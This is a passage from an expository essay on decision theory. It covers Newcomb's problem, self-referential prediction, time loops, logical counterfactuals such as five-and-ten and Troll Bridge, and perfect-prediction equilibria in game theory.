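The escape also makes the predictor less accurate. The agent described earlier takes both transparent boxes if the second is full and only one if it is empty. If the predictor fills the box with probability 1/2, she takes one box half the time, so a forecast of 50% is correct. But this isn't a perfect predictor, because it fills the box whenever she takes both and leaves it empty whenever she takes one, which is wrong every time. She receives $1,001,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $500,500.

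*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* claims, much more generally, that it is always possible to predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. It draws on outcome indistinguishability. Roughly, forecasts meet this standard if a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish real outcomes from outcomes generated using the forecast probabilities. Forecasts can pass such tests without being right about each act, so the result is compatible with there being contrarians.

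### Is Newcomb's problem ill-formed?

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can solve Newcomb's problem because nobody can understand it. To face the problem, you have to believe that the contents of the closed box depend on a prediction of how many boxes you will take. They argue that this prediction must be about what you will do while holding that belief, since without it you would have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, and two-boxing would be trivially correct. But the belief is itself about the prediction, so describing the prediction requires describing the belief, which requires describing the prediction again. They conclude that a full description would be infinitely long, whatever the predictor's accuracy, and they find a similar regress in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

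We could try to avoid the regress by leaving out the predictor and telling the agent only that the million is likely given that she takes one box. Maitzen and Wilson reply that this conditional probability is undefined if she is certain that she won't take one box. They say a rational agent will be certain of that unless she already accepts that the million is likely if she takes one box. So she would have to accept the conditional probability before it was defined. This reply assumes that she has decided what to do before considering her reasons. While she is still undecided, she can give both acts a positive probability.

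Their main argument also fails, because a description can refer to itself without being infinitely long. For example, the equation x = 1 + x/2 is short and its only solution is 2, even though we could keep replacing x with the right-hand side forever. Dai's program for Newcomb's problem is also finite, and the input it gives the agent could include the sentence "a predictor has forecast your response to this message".

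Maitzen and Wilson anticipate the reply that the prediction is about "those circumstances", and object that this still doesn't say what the circumstances are. But we can identify a choice without listing everything the chooser believes. For example, the prediction could be about how many boxes she will take from this table at noon.

The problem has been compared to the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which looks meaningful but arguably isn't. The comparison suggests that we should test whether a description has exactly one consistent answer, rather than whether it refers to itself. The Liar has none, since it is false if it is true and true if it is false. In this it resembles a contrarian, who does the opposite of what is predicted. "This sentence is true" resembles a conformist, who does whatever is predicted, since we can consistently call it either true or false. In Newcomb's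 original problem, the agent can't see the prediction, so her act doesn't vary with it. Exactly one prediction is right, and the problem is well-formed for her. The transparent version in which the prediction depends on her actual choice is ill-formed for some agents because of how they respond to the box, not because of a regress.

### Loops in time

Time travel lets an event affect its own causes, which leads to the same equation. Ismael quotes John Earman's example of a rocket that can fire a probe into its own past. The rocket fires unless a safety switch is on, and a sensor turns the switch on if it detects the probe arriving. If the rocket fires, the sensor detects the probe and the rocket doesn't fire. If it doesn't fire, the sensor detects nothing and the rocket fires.

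A consistent history is still possible if something breaks. A time traveller who tries to kill his own grandfather might slip on a banana peel, and Earman's sensor might fail. But the universe's initial conditions would then have to guarantee that something always went wrong. Ismael points out that giving a contrarian device enough information to determine the future would have the same effect as sending the information back in time. Ordinary deterministic laws don't restrict initial conditions in this way, which Ismael takes as a sign that no such predictor could exist inside the universe.

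Other stories have more than one consistent history. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, discuss a case from Nikk Effingham in which his future self arrives, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. The past can't change, so the war seems certain. But his friends could trick him into believing that there had been a war, poison him with polonium and send him back to give the same report. Effingham thinks this would be rational. The report fits both histories, and what the friends do helps determine which one is real. Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that a causal decision theorist can still coherently recommend two-boxing in Newcomb problems that involve time travel.

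We can also ask which loops would be safe however people behaved. Suppose each party in a loop receives an input and returns an output, using any rule it likes. Let f stand for all these rules together, and let w be the function that turns everyone's outputs into everyone's inputs. The inputs x must then satisfy

x = w(f(x)).

In *Device-independent test of causal order and relations to fixed-points* (2015), Baumeler and Wolf show that a deterministic process of this kind is logically consistent if and only if the equation has exactly one solution for every choice of f. *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent* (2025) calls the case with no solution the "grandfather antinomy" and the case with several the "bootstrap antinomy". It adds that if there is only one party, w must be constant, so what the party receives can't depend on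 what it does.

This explains the results for the transparent boxes. The agent's input is what she sees in the box, and her output is her choice. If the predictor fills the box according to her actual choice, w returns "full" for one-boxing and "empty" for two-boxing. Since w isn't constant, some policies must lead to no world, as the contrarian policy does, or to several, as the conformist policy does. In Newcomb's original problem, the agent sees the same closed box whatever she chooses, so w is constant and every policy leads to exactly one world.

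With three parties, a loop can always have exactly one consistent solution, even if everyone's input depends on what the others do and no party acts first. In one example, the parties are arranged in a circle and each returns 0 or 1. Each party receives 1 if the next party returns 0 and the one after that returns 1, and 0 otherwise. The consistent inputs depend on what each party would return on receiving 0. If all three would return the same number, they all receive 0. If not, exactly one party is followed by a party that would return 0 and then one that would return 1. That party receives 1, and the other two receive 0 whatever the first one returns.

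## How can an agent that knows its own workings suppose that it acts otherwise?

A contrarian agent falsifies any prediction it hears. An agent that can read its own program may be able to work out what it will do without hearing a prediction. If it does, supposing that it acts otherwise contradicts something it knows, but to choose well it has to compare the other acts with the one it expects to take.

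So far, an observer outside the problem has compared the agents by putting a one-boxer into the gaps in the world, noting the payoff, and then doing the same with a two-boxer. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* calls this an external problem. In a reflective problem, an agent considers its own decision with full knowledge of its source code. An observer can ask which decision brings the most utility, but an agent that knows it maximises utility has to ask which decision brings the most utility for a utility maximiser. Unless two acts tie, only one decision is consistent with being a utility maximiser.

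In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that the observer's task looks easy because of how we set problems up. By the time we can consider putting in a different agent, we have already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for it, and making that division is most of the task. An agent inside the world can't observe how its payoff depends on its action. Conditional probabilities again fail for any action the agent is certain it won't take.

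### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. There is no predictor. The agent is a program A, the world is a program U that pays whatever A takes, and each can refer to the other's code. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

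where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although we would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10. One reason is that the arrow is the logician's "if", which makes a statement true whenever its first half is false. The other is Löb's theorem, which says that, for any sentence S, a proof system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which S is a contradiction. "If S is provable, then S is true" then amounts to saying that the system is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

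Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since $5 is more than nothing, it takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.
6. The agent can prove step 5 by examining the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove S.
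7. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and S is true. But "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, which makes "if it takes the $10, it gets $1,000" true as well. By design, the agent treats this kind of "if" as information about what an act would bring. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. Further thought doesn't correct the mistake, and the agent never takes the $10, so it never sees what would happen.

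*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem. It describes an agent that receives a proof from a malicious proof searcher, checks that the proof is valid, and obeys it. The check doesn't protect the agent, because the spurious proof is valid. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that the agent commits itself in the same way whether an adversary presents the proof or the agent thinks of it.

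The program above does treat the bills unequally, since it takes the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches through proofs, shortest first, until it finds one that shows what both acts yield, and then takes the better act. This agent takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if we replace the world with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes in length, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

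An observer outside the problem can make such errors too. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein examine a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and recommends the first act that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and we use the procedure to advise an agent that always plays Low. We can prove that this agent doesn't play Med, so we can also prove that if it plays Med, it gets 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med. Comparing different agents would have shown that High is best, but this procedure kept the agent's code fixed.

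### Playing chicken

The usual repair, known as playing chicken, is to have the agent take any act that it proves it won't take. In five-and-ten, as a comment in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* explains, the agent takes the $10 if it proves that it takes the $5. If the agent's proof system is sound, no such proof exists, because the agent would respond to it by taking the $10, making its conclusion false. The Löb argument then fails at step 2, because a proof of S no longer guarantees that the agent takes the $5. An agent that could prove it would take the $5 would take the $10 instead.

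The agent would now act against any proof it found about its own action, but others can still predict it. Someone who assumes that its proof system is sound can work out that the chicken rule is never triggered and that the agent takes the $10. The agent can't use the same argument, because it can't prove that its own proof system is consistent.

Soares and Fallenstein's procedure has a similar safeguard when an agent uses it to decide how to act. Suppose the agent could prove that it won't perform act *a*. It could then prove that *a* leads to the best outcome, so it would have to perform *a* or another act that provably leads to the best outcome. Performing *a* would contradict the first proof. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or it can't rule out any of its acts and all the proofs it finds are genuine. But the procedure has to determine whether any proof exists, which no ordinary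 program can do in general. It also offers no way to choose when chance prevents the agent from proving what an act will lead to.

An agent that reasons with probabilities can leave itself a little uncertain about its act. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this makes its expectations well-defined but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent is confident that it always takes the left path, and that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then associates going right with being insane and the harm that would follow. If this is why it always goes left, it has made a mistake, because the association is no evidence of where the right path leads.

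The agent could instead try each act now and then, at random moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. This works in many cases, but an act done at random can have different results from the same act done as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may fail to foresee a random theft or may see no point in punishing it, but would reject an applicant whose policy was to steal. An applicant who learned only from random thefts would conclude that stealing is a good policy.

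### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski uses another problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, to argue that playing chicken isn't enough. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or take a worse route for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the simplest version, the troll does this if the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent. The agent performs the act for which it can prove the highest payoff, a method that avoids the spurious proof in five-and-ten.

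Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has proved T but crosses anyway.
2. It crosses only if it has also proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. It has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, from which it follows that it doesn't cross. But it does cross, which we could prove by running its program, so its logic is inconsistent.
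4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if T is provable, T is true. By Löb's theorem, T is provable, and the agent stays off the bridge.

Demski can accept the agent's decision not to cross, since an agent that relies on proof can't establish that its logic is consistent. But he objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed. The agent reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

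An agent that reasons with probabilities makes the wrong decision. Suppose it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, stays if it gives staying a probability of zero, and otherwise maximises expected utility. Taking an action because it has probability zero is a form of playing chicken, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. A similar Löb argument makes the agent certain that crossing would lead to an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing was worth 10. According to Demski, an agent that learns from repeated play might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop.

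One reader found this reasoning sane because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is good, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. Demski compares the agent to a chess player, who has to judge whether a move is insane by working out its consequences, without assuming that she would be insane to play it. Otherwise she might avoid a good move only because she never plays it.

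Demski also compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, where agents that follow EDT refrain from smoking because smoking is evidence of a hidden defect. In Troll Bridge, crossing is evidence of a defect in the agent's logic. An agent using either EDT or proof search adds the act to what it knows and works out what follows, as though it had observed itself acting.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions two relatively easy ways to pass the test. We can loosen the link between logic and belief, so that the agent doesn't become certain of everything it proves. Or we can give the agent counterfactuals that don't come from proofs, such as ones based on physical or logical causality. But proof search was attractive because it seemed to let the agent work out the consequences of its acts without a separate account of counterfactuals.

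### Forgetting who one is

Leong proposes that the agent forget enough about itself for several agents to fit what remains. In front of the transparent boxes, it erases everything that reveals its decision. Since the predictor is perfect, this includes the sight of the million. Both one-boxers and two-boxers now fit the description, so the agent can compare their payoffs just as an observer would, and it takes one box. (To say why the two-boxer's box is empty, Leong still needs the predictor to test a response to an input.)

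In five-and-ten, the agent remembers only that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p,

which is highest when p is 0. No spurious proof arises, because what the agent remembers doesn't determine its act. It can forget that it maximises utility and still pick the best option. Leong regards playing chicken as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten what it will do.

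Sometimes the agent seems to need the knowledge it erased. Suppose that after taking one transparent box, an agent can choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while after taking both it can choose between nothing and $10 million. These are the totals:

| Act in front of the boxes | Later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes one | $2,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Takes both | Nothing | $1,000 |
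| Takes both | $10 million | $10,001,000 |

If the agent forgets everything about how it decides, neither act in front of the boxes has a single payoff, because the payoff also depends on a later choice. If it remembers that it maximises utility, it knows it will take the larger sum later, but it could also work out what it does in front of the boxes, and would have nothing to decide. Leong's solution is to compare policies that cover all three decisions, which are the choice of boxes and the later choice after each act. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million. Each policy already specifies the later choice, so the agent can safely forget that it maximises utility.

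Leong later came to think that "erasure" was a misleading term. He had always doubted that an agent looking at a million dollars should have to forget it. In his revised account, he instead relaxes an assumption, replacing "the agent sees a full box" with "the agent sees a full box, or the predictor simulates it seeing one". The predictor simulates every agent this way, so the new assumption excludes no agent and has the same effect as deleting the old one. But Leong finds it easier to defend as a reading of the original problem. He adds that whether the altered problem still counts as the same one is a matter of social convention, not mathematics.

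The convention affects the advice. If we still assume that the agent sees a full box and relax the predictor's perfection instead, a two-boxer can see the million and leave with $1,001,000, which is the case that critics of FDT have in mind. When one reader wrote a short program to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome, Leong replied that we need not only a correct program but also an argument that it represents the stated problem, in which the agent itself, not a simulation of it, sees the full box.

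### Supposing that a function returns something else

FDT requires the agent to suppose that its decision function returns something it doesn't, which is a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical difficulty, not a philosophical one. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's own output did. They treat the imagined scenarios as notes on scratch paper and don't claim that they are possible worlds.

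The comparison with mathematicians fits an agent that hasn't yet worked out its output. An agent that already has a proof of what it will do is more like someone asking what would follow if a proven theorem were false. Soares and Fallenstein give an example where that question still seems to make sense. We can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. That description would still seem right after someone proved that P and NP differ. Yet Soares and Fallenstein concede that, by the principle of explosion, any other consequence would be formally just as valid.

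Philosophers disagree about whether a counterpossible can be false. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate the dispute with two claims about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass:

- If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.
- If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised.

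Only the second sounds true. Vacuists, including Timothy Williamson, hold that both are true because the supposition is impossible, and they value the stronger logic this view preserves. Non-vacuists hold that some counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are false. Daniel Nolan adds impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones and requires that every possible world be closer to ours than any impossible one, so ordinary counterfactuals keep their usual logic.

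Huang and Wen further distinguish metaphysical impossibilities from logical ones. It is metaphysically impossible for gold to have atomic number 50, but we can suppose that it does without contradicting ourselves and still conclude that gold would be a metal. So they keep classical logic in such worlds and drop it only in worlds that violate logic itself. This offers FDT limited help, because supposing that the agent's algorithm returns an output it doesn't actually return contradicts the axioms of arithmetic. An agent that keeps those axioms is therefore supposing a world that violates logic, and in that world logic alone doesn't determine what the predictor predicted. Something else has to connect the output with the prediction, and FDT was supposed to explain that connection.

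Schwarz raises three worries about FDT's supposition. The first is that in a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something impossible and accept whatever follows. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The second is that an agent who makes the supposition presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. The third is that her degrees of belief then no longer obey the laws of probability, as Yudkowsky and Soares need them to for a theorem they want to adapt from CDT.

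Schwarz also asks what the agent should hold fixed. If FDT in fact gives one answer to problem P and another to problem P′, does the answer to P′ stay the same when the agent supposes a different answer to P? If it doesn't, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. Neal has a related doubt about predictors that only sort people into categories. These predictors base their forecasts on what earlier participants did, and those participants also had decision functions. An agent who supposes a different output for her own function might also have to suppose that the earlier participants acted differently, which Neal calls a "rather extravagant hypothetical".

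Schwarz instead proposes that the agent suppose it is the kind of agent who chooses A, which avoids the mathematical falsehood. But an agent that has read its own code and worked out that the code returns B can't simply add this supposition to what it knows. It first has to stop assuming that it runs that code, which is a form of Leong's forgetting.

### Source code that depends on the choice

Jessica Taylor describes a robot that learns that its source code is A and then performs act X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have performed Y instead, but a world in which it ran A and performed Y would be logically incoherent. Taylor proposes two ways to do without such worlds.

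One answer is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider what follows if it performs X and what follows if it performs Y. These are the logician's "if" statements again, and they are useful only while the robot is uncertain, because once it knows that it performs X, every statement beginning "if I perform Y" is automatically true. Taylor sees a kind of relativism in this, because an observer who already knows what the robot does can't use such statements to judge whether it chose well. The approach is also vulnerable to spurious proofs.

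Taylor came to prefer the other proposal, in which the source code depends on the policy. If the robot had responded to seeing code A by doing Y, its code would have been something else, perhaps B, and it would never have seen A. The programmers would have written B, so something earlier would have been different too. This resembles Leong's raw counterfactuals, but here the robot's view of its own code changes with the choice. The drawback is that what an agent sees can now depend on its whole policy, not only on its earlier acts.

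Taylor argues that such an agent doesn't need to play chicken. A spurious proof begins by showing that the agent's code, A, performs X. But when the agent considers Y, it supposes that it has different code, so the proof doesn't prevent it from working out what would happen if it did Y.

Demski doubts that this leads to good decisions. Suppose an agent has repeatedly chosen between left, which has always paid $10, and right, which pays $5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. Such programs may be most common in worlds very different from ours, where right probably pays $100. The agent would then go right and get $5.

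Taylor replied that any account requires imagining something odd here, and that a pure optimiser choosing the worse path is odder than an agent that turns out not to be a pure optimiser. Another reader suggested changing the code as little as possible, by imagining a program A′ that matches A except that it returns Y in this situation. That keeps the agent from considering strange worlds. But Taylor acknowledged that in Troll Bridge, the troll could count a special exception in the code as a dumb reason for crossing.

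### Explaining counterfactuals with counterfactuals

Leong has come to suspect that nobody can explain what counterfactuals are without using them. Only one course of events happens, so counterfactuals don't seem to exist in the world as tables do, but we still need them. Even a purely mechanical account of a system has to specify what it does if it receives certain strings of symbols, including some it never receives. Testing a scientific theory also requires claims such as "if we ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false". Leong offered a $1,000 prize for the best essay on the idea.

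One commenter replied that the brain builds a model of the world, and that counterfactual reasoning is a set of operations on that model. On this view, a bad decision in Newcomb's problem isn't evidence of a deeper, correct kind of counterfactual, just as a program mistaking a dog for a cat isn't evidence of a perfect kind of image recognition. Leong agreed that counterfactuals belong to our models, and thinks evolution gave us the habit of using them because it worked. But he pointed out that we can only say a habit works well by comparing it with what would have happened without it.

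Leong's own method is circular in the same way. He wants the agent to forget only information that doesn't affect the outcome, but to find out whether a fact affects the outcome, the agent has to ask what the outcome would have been if the fact had been different.

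## What happens when several players predict one another perfectly?

In most of the problems so far, one agent chooses and a predictor follows a fixed rule. In a game, every player has their own aims and may try to predict what the others will do. When players move in turn, we can draw the game as a tree. One player moves at each branching point, and each path ends in a payoff for every player.

Suppose Peter can stop, which gives both players 0, or pass to Mary. If he passes, Mary chooses between (1, 1) and (−1, 2), where the first number is Peter's payoff and the second is hers. Fourny and colleagues call this the assurance game.

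Game theorists call a player's policy a strategy. Mary's strategy includes a move even if Peter stops and she never gets to make it. The usual solution, backward induction, starts with the last move and works back. If Peter passed, Mary would choose (−1, 2), because she prefers 2 to 1. Passing would therefore give Peter −1, while stopping gives him 0, so he stops. Both get 0 because of what Mary would have done, although both would prefer (1, 1).

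### Small mistakes

The standard solution concept in game theory, the Nash equilibrium, puts few limits on such moves. It is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Suppose Peter stops, and let q be the probability that Mary would choose (1, 1) if he passed. His average payoff from passing would be q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so he has no reason to pass as long as q is at most 1/2. Mary gets 0 whatever q is. Every value of q from 0 to 1/2 therefore gives a Nash equilibrium, even though choosing (1, 1) would give her less than her other option if she ever had to move.

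Reinhard Selten's solution was to suppose that players occasionally make a move by mistake. If Peter passes by mistake with probability ε, Mary's expected payoff is

ε[q + 2(1 − q)] = ε(2 − q).

This is highest when q is 0, however small ε is, so Mary should always choose (−1, 2). We then let ε shrink to zero and keep only the equilibria we can reach this way. Game theorists call them "perfect", in a sense unrelated to prediction. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) includes a game in which a player may choose the worse of two moves up to half the time in a Nash equilibrium, but never in a perfect one.

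Leong's example of the fallible driver also relied on rare errors, but those were errors of prediction. Here the error is in Peter's action, so he can foresee Mary's choice correctly and still pass by accident.

### Relying on moves that rational players never reach

Backward induction looks stranger in longer games. In the Take-or-Leave game, a referee adds dollars to a pot one at a time, and Peter and Mary take turns to take the pot or leave it. The game ends when someone takes it. The other player gets a smaller sum, which also grows over time. A version with five dollars could have these payoffs:

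| Pot | Who can take it | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Peter | 1 | 0 |
| $2 | Mary | 0 | 2 |
| $3 | Peter | 3 | 1 |
| $4 | Mary | 2 | 4 |
| $5 | Peter | 5 | 3 |

Mary would take $4 to stop Peter from taking $5. Peter would therefore take $3, and Mary would therefore take $2, so Peter takes the first dollar.

We reached this conclusion by assuming that the players would still be rational when the pot reached $4. But if they are rational and know this about each other, the pot never gets past $1. If Mary sees $2 on the table, she has evidence that Peter doesn't reason as we supposed, so it is unclear why she should expect him to reason that way later. This problem is called the backward induction paradox. Under Selten's approach, she treats Peter's move as an isolated mistake and expects him to play rationally from then on.

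Fourny and colleagues trace the paradox to the assumption that earlier moves would have been the same whatever a player chose now. They also describe a dispute between Robert Aumann, who proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction, and Robert Stalnaker, who denied it. Joseph Halpern argued that both were right because each meant something different by the claim that a player would be rational if the game reached a certain point.

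### Eliminating outcomes that nobody could foresee

Jean-Pierre Dupuy assumed the opposite, that all the players know the outcome in advance and that if any of them had chosen differently, the others would have anticipated that choice instead. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy built the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium on this idea. It is an outcome that the players still bring about when they all foresee it, which makes it a fixed point in the same sense as a published forecast that comes true.

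They find it by eliminating outcomes according to two principles:

1. Consider a point that the game reaches and an outcome that lies beyond it. If the player to move could take a different branch in which every remaining outcome is better for them, we discard the original outcome. Had they foreseen it, they would have left the path to it.
2. If every remaining outcome in one branch is better for the player to move than every remaining outcome in the others, they take that branch. We discard the other branches.

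We start at the first move, discard the outcomes we can, follow the chosen branch to the next move, and repeat. Suppose Peter moves first and has two branches. His possible payoffs are 1 and −1 in the left branch, and 4, 0, 2, 5 and 3 in the right. We first discard −1, because every payoff on the right is better. Only 1 now remains on the left, so we discard the 0 on the right because it is worse than 1. Every remaining payoff on the right is better than 1, so Peter goes right.

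As a shortcut, we can find the branch with the mover's highest payoff and discard the others. Within that branch, we also discard any outcome that gives the mover less than the best payoff in the discarded branches. Here the highest payoff is 5 and the best on the left is 1, so 4, 2, 5 and 3 remain, as before.

In the assurance game, the players can't foresee (−1, 2), because if they did, Peter would stop and get 0 instead of −1. With that outcome ruled out, passing can lead only to (1, 1), so Peter passes and Mary chooses (1, 1).

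Fourny and colleagues argue that we can consistently use the option of stopping to rule out (−1, 2) and then rule out stopping too, because we never claimed that Peter stops. We showed only that he would stop if (−1, 2) were the known outcome, which it isn't.

The same reasoning changes the result of the Take-or-Leave game. We discard the ending at $2, because Peter would have taken $1. Every later ending gives him more than $1, so he leaves the first dollar, and Mary has to leave the second. We discard the ending at $4 for the same reason, so Peter takes $5 and Mary gets $3.

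### The hitchhiker again

*Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics* (Baczyk and Fourny, 2023) illustrates the assurance game with a baker who can hand over a loaf before the customer pays. The game has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the driver in Peter's role and the hitchhiker in Mary's.

| Assurance game | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|
| Peter stops: (0, 0) | The driver leaves the hitchhiker in the desert |
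| Peter passes, Mary chooses (1, 1) | The driver gives a lift, and the hitchhiker pays |
| Peter passes, Mary chooses (−1, 2) | The driver gives a lift, and the hitchhiker refuses |

The payoffs differ from those in Parfit's problem, but only how each player ranks the outcomes matters. Backward induction leaves the hitchhiker in the desert, as CDT does. In the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, the hitchhiker pays, as under FDT.

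A follower of FDT pays because that policy has the best result, whereas Mary chooses (1, 1) because the other choice is inconsistent with Peter's having passed to her. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Dupuy expresses Mary's reasoning as a moral rule against acts that others would have prevented if they had anticipated them.

### One equilibrium, but not always a better one

Fourny and colleagues prove that exactly one Perfect Prediction Equilibrium exists in every finite game in which players know all earlier moves, nothing depends on chance, and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. At each step, we can't discard the mover's favourite outcome, because no branch guarantees anything better, so at least one outcome always survives. Outcomes can't survive in two branches, because the mover's least preferred survivor would then be worse than every survivor in the other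 branch, and the first principle would have eliminated it.

They also show that the equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for both players. If one were, we must have discarded it at some step because the mover could guarantee something better. But the equilibrium survived that step, so it gives the mover at least the guaranteed payoff, which is more than the discarded outcome gives. The discarded outcome therefore can't be better for both players.

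This doesn't mean that both players do better than under backward induction. Fourny and colleagues list all 18 games in which Peter may stop or pass, Mary has two choices if he passes, and each player ranks the three outcomes 0, 1 and 2. The two methods agree in 15 of them. The table shows the other three, and what happens in each if Peter predicts Mary's policy perfectly and she chooses the policy best for her.

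| If Peter stops | If he passes, Mary chooses | Backward induction | Perfect Prediction Equilibrium | Mary's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) or (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 2) or (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 2) | (0, 1) or (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |

The first row is the assurance game with different numbers. In the other two, Mary gets her worst outcome in the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium.

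The last row is the most troubling. If Mary is someone who would choose (0, 1), a perfect predictor in Peter's position foresees this and stops, so she gets 2, her favourite outcome, in a consistent world. The first principle correctly shows that she can't choose (0, 1) after Peter has passed. But the equilibrium then has Peter pass and Mary accept 0, even though he would never have passed if she were someone who would choose (0, 1). So the equilibrium can differ from what we get by inserting different policies into the world and comparing the results.

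### When players move at the same time

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* extends the idea to games in which players choose simultaneously, and calls the result the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. This equilibrium assumes that in every possible world, players are rational and know one another's strategies. To find it, we work out the highest payoff each player can guarantee, discard every outcome that gives any player less than their guarantee, and repeat using only the outcomes that remain.

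In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 1, so we discard the two outcomes in which someone gets 0. Cooperating now guarantees 2, so we also discard mutual defection, which leaves only mutual cooperation.

Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same result with what he called superrationality. He argued that players in identical positions who reason equally well must make the same choice. The elimination doesn't rely on symmetry, so we can also use it when the players have different options or payoffs.

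When players move simultaneously, a game still has at most one equilibrium, which is Pareto-optimal, but some games have none. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but Ann prefers the cinema and Ben the theatre. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben goes to the cinema | Ben goes to the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to the cinema | (4, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Ann goes to the theatre | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |

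Ann and Ben can each guarantee 2 by going to their own favourite place, so we discard (1, 1). Going to the other's favourite place now guarantees 3, so we discard (2, 2). Only the two meetings are left, so Ann can guarantee 4 by going to the cinema and Ben can guarantee 4 by going to the theatre. No outcome gives both of them 4, so we discard both meetings too. The theory therefore has no solution for this game, even though Ann and Ben would both rather meet anywhere than spend the evening apart.

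*Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) covers games in which players know some earlier moves but not others, for instance because they choose in separate rooms. Both earlier equilibria are special cases of its equilibrium, which is again unique when it exists and Pareto-optimal.

### Players who might be found out

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) makes the weaker assumption that each player believes only that the others might notice a change in that player's strategy.

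For example, two firms must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a large penalty p. Each firm discusses its plan with its board, and the plan leaks with probability ε. If each firm believes that the other will sue only if it learns of a plan to sue, then planning to sue is worth r − εp on average. Not suing is worth 0, so neither firm sues if εp is greater than r. With a reward of $1 million and a penalty of $100 million, neither firm sues if the chance of a leak is above 1%.

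Halpern and Pass represent these beliefs with a function that takes a state of the world, a player and a new strategy, and returns the state that would result if the player switched. If the other players' strategies and beliefs never change in response, the theory reduces to the standard one. If they can change in any way, very few strategies are irrational, because a strategy can be ruled out only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of another.

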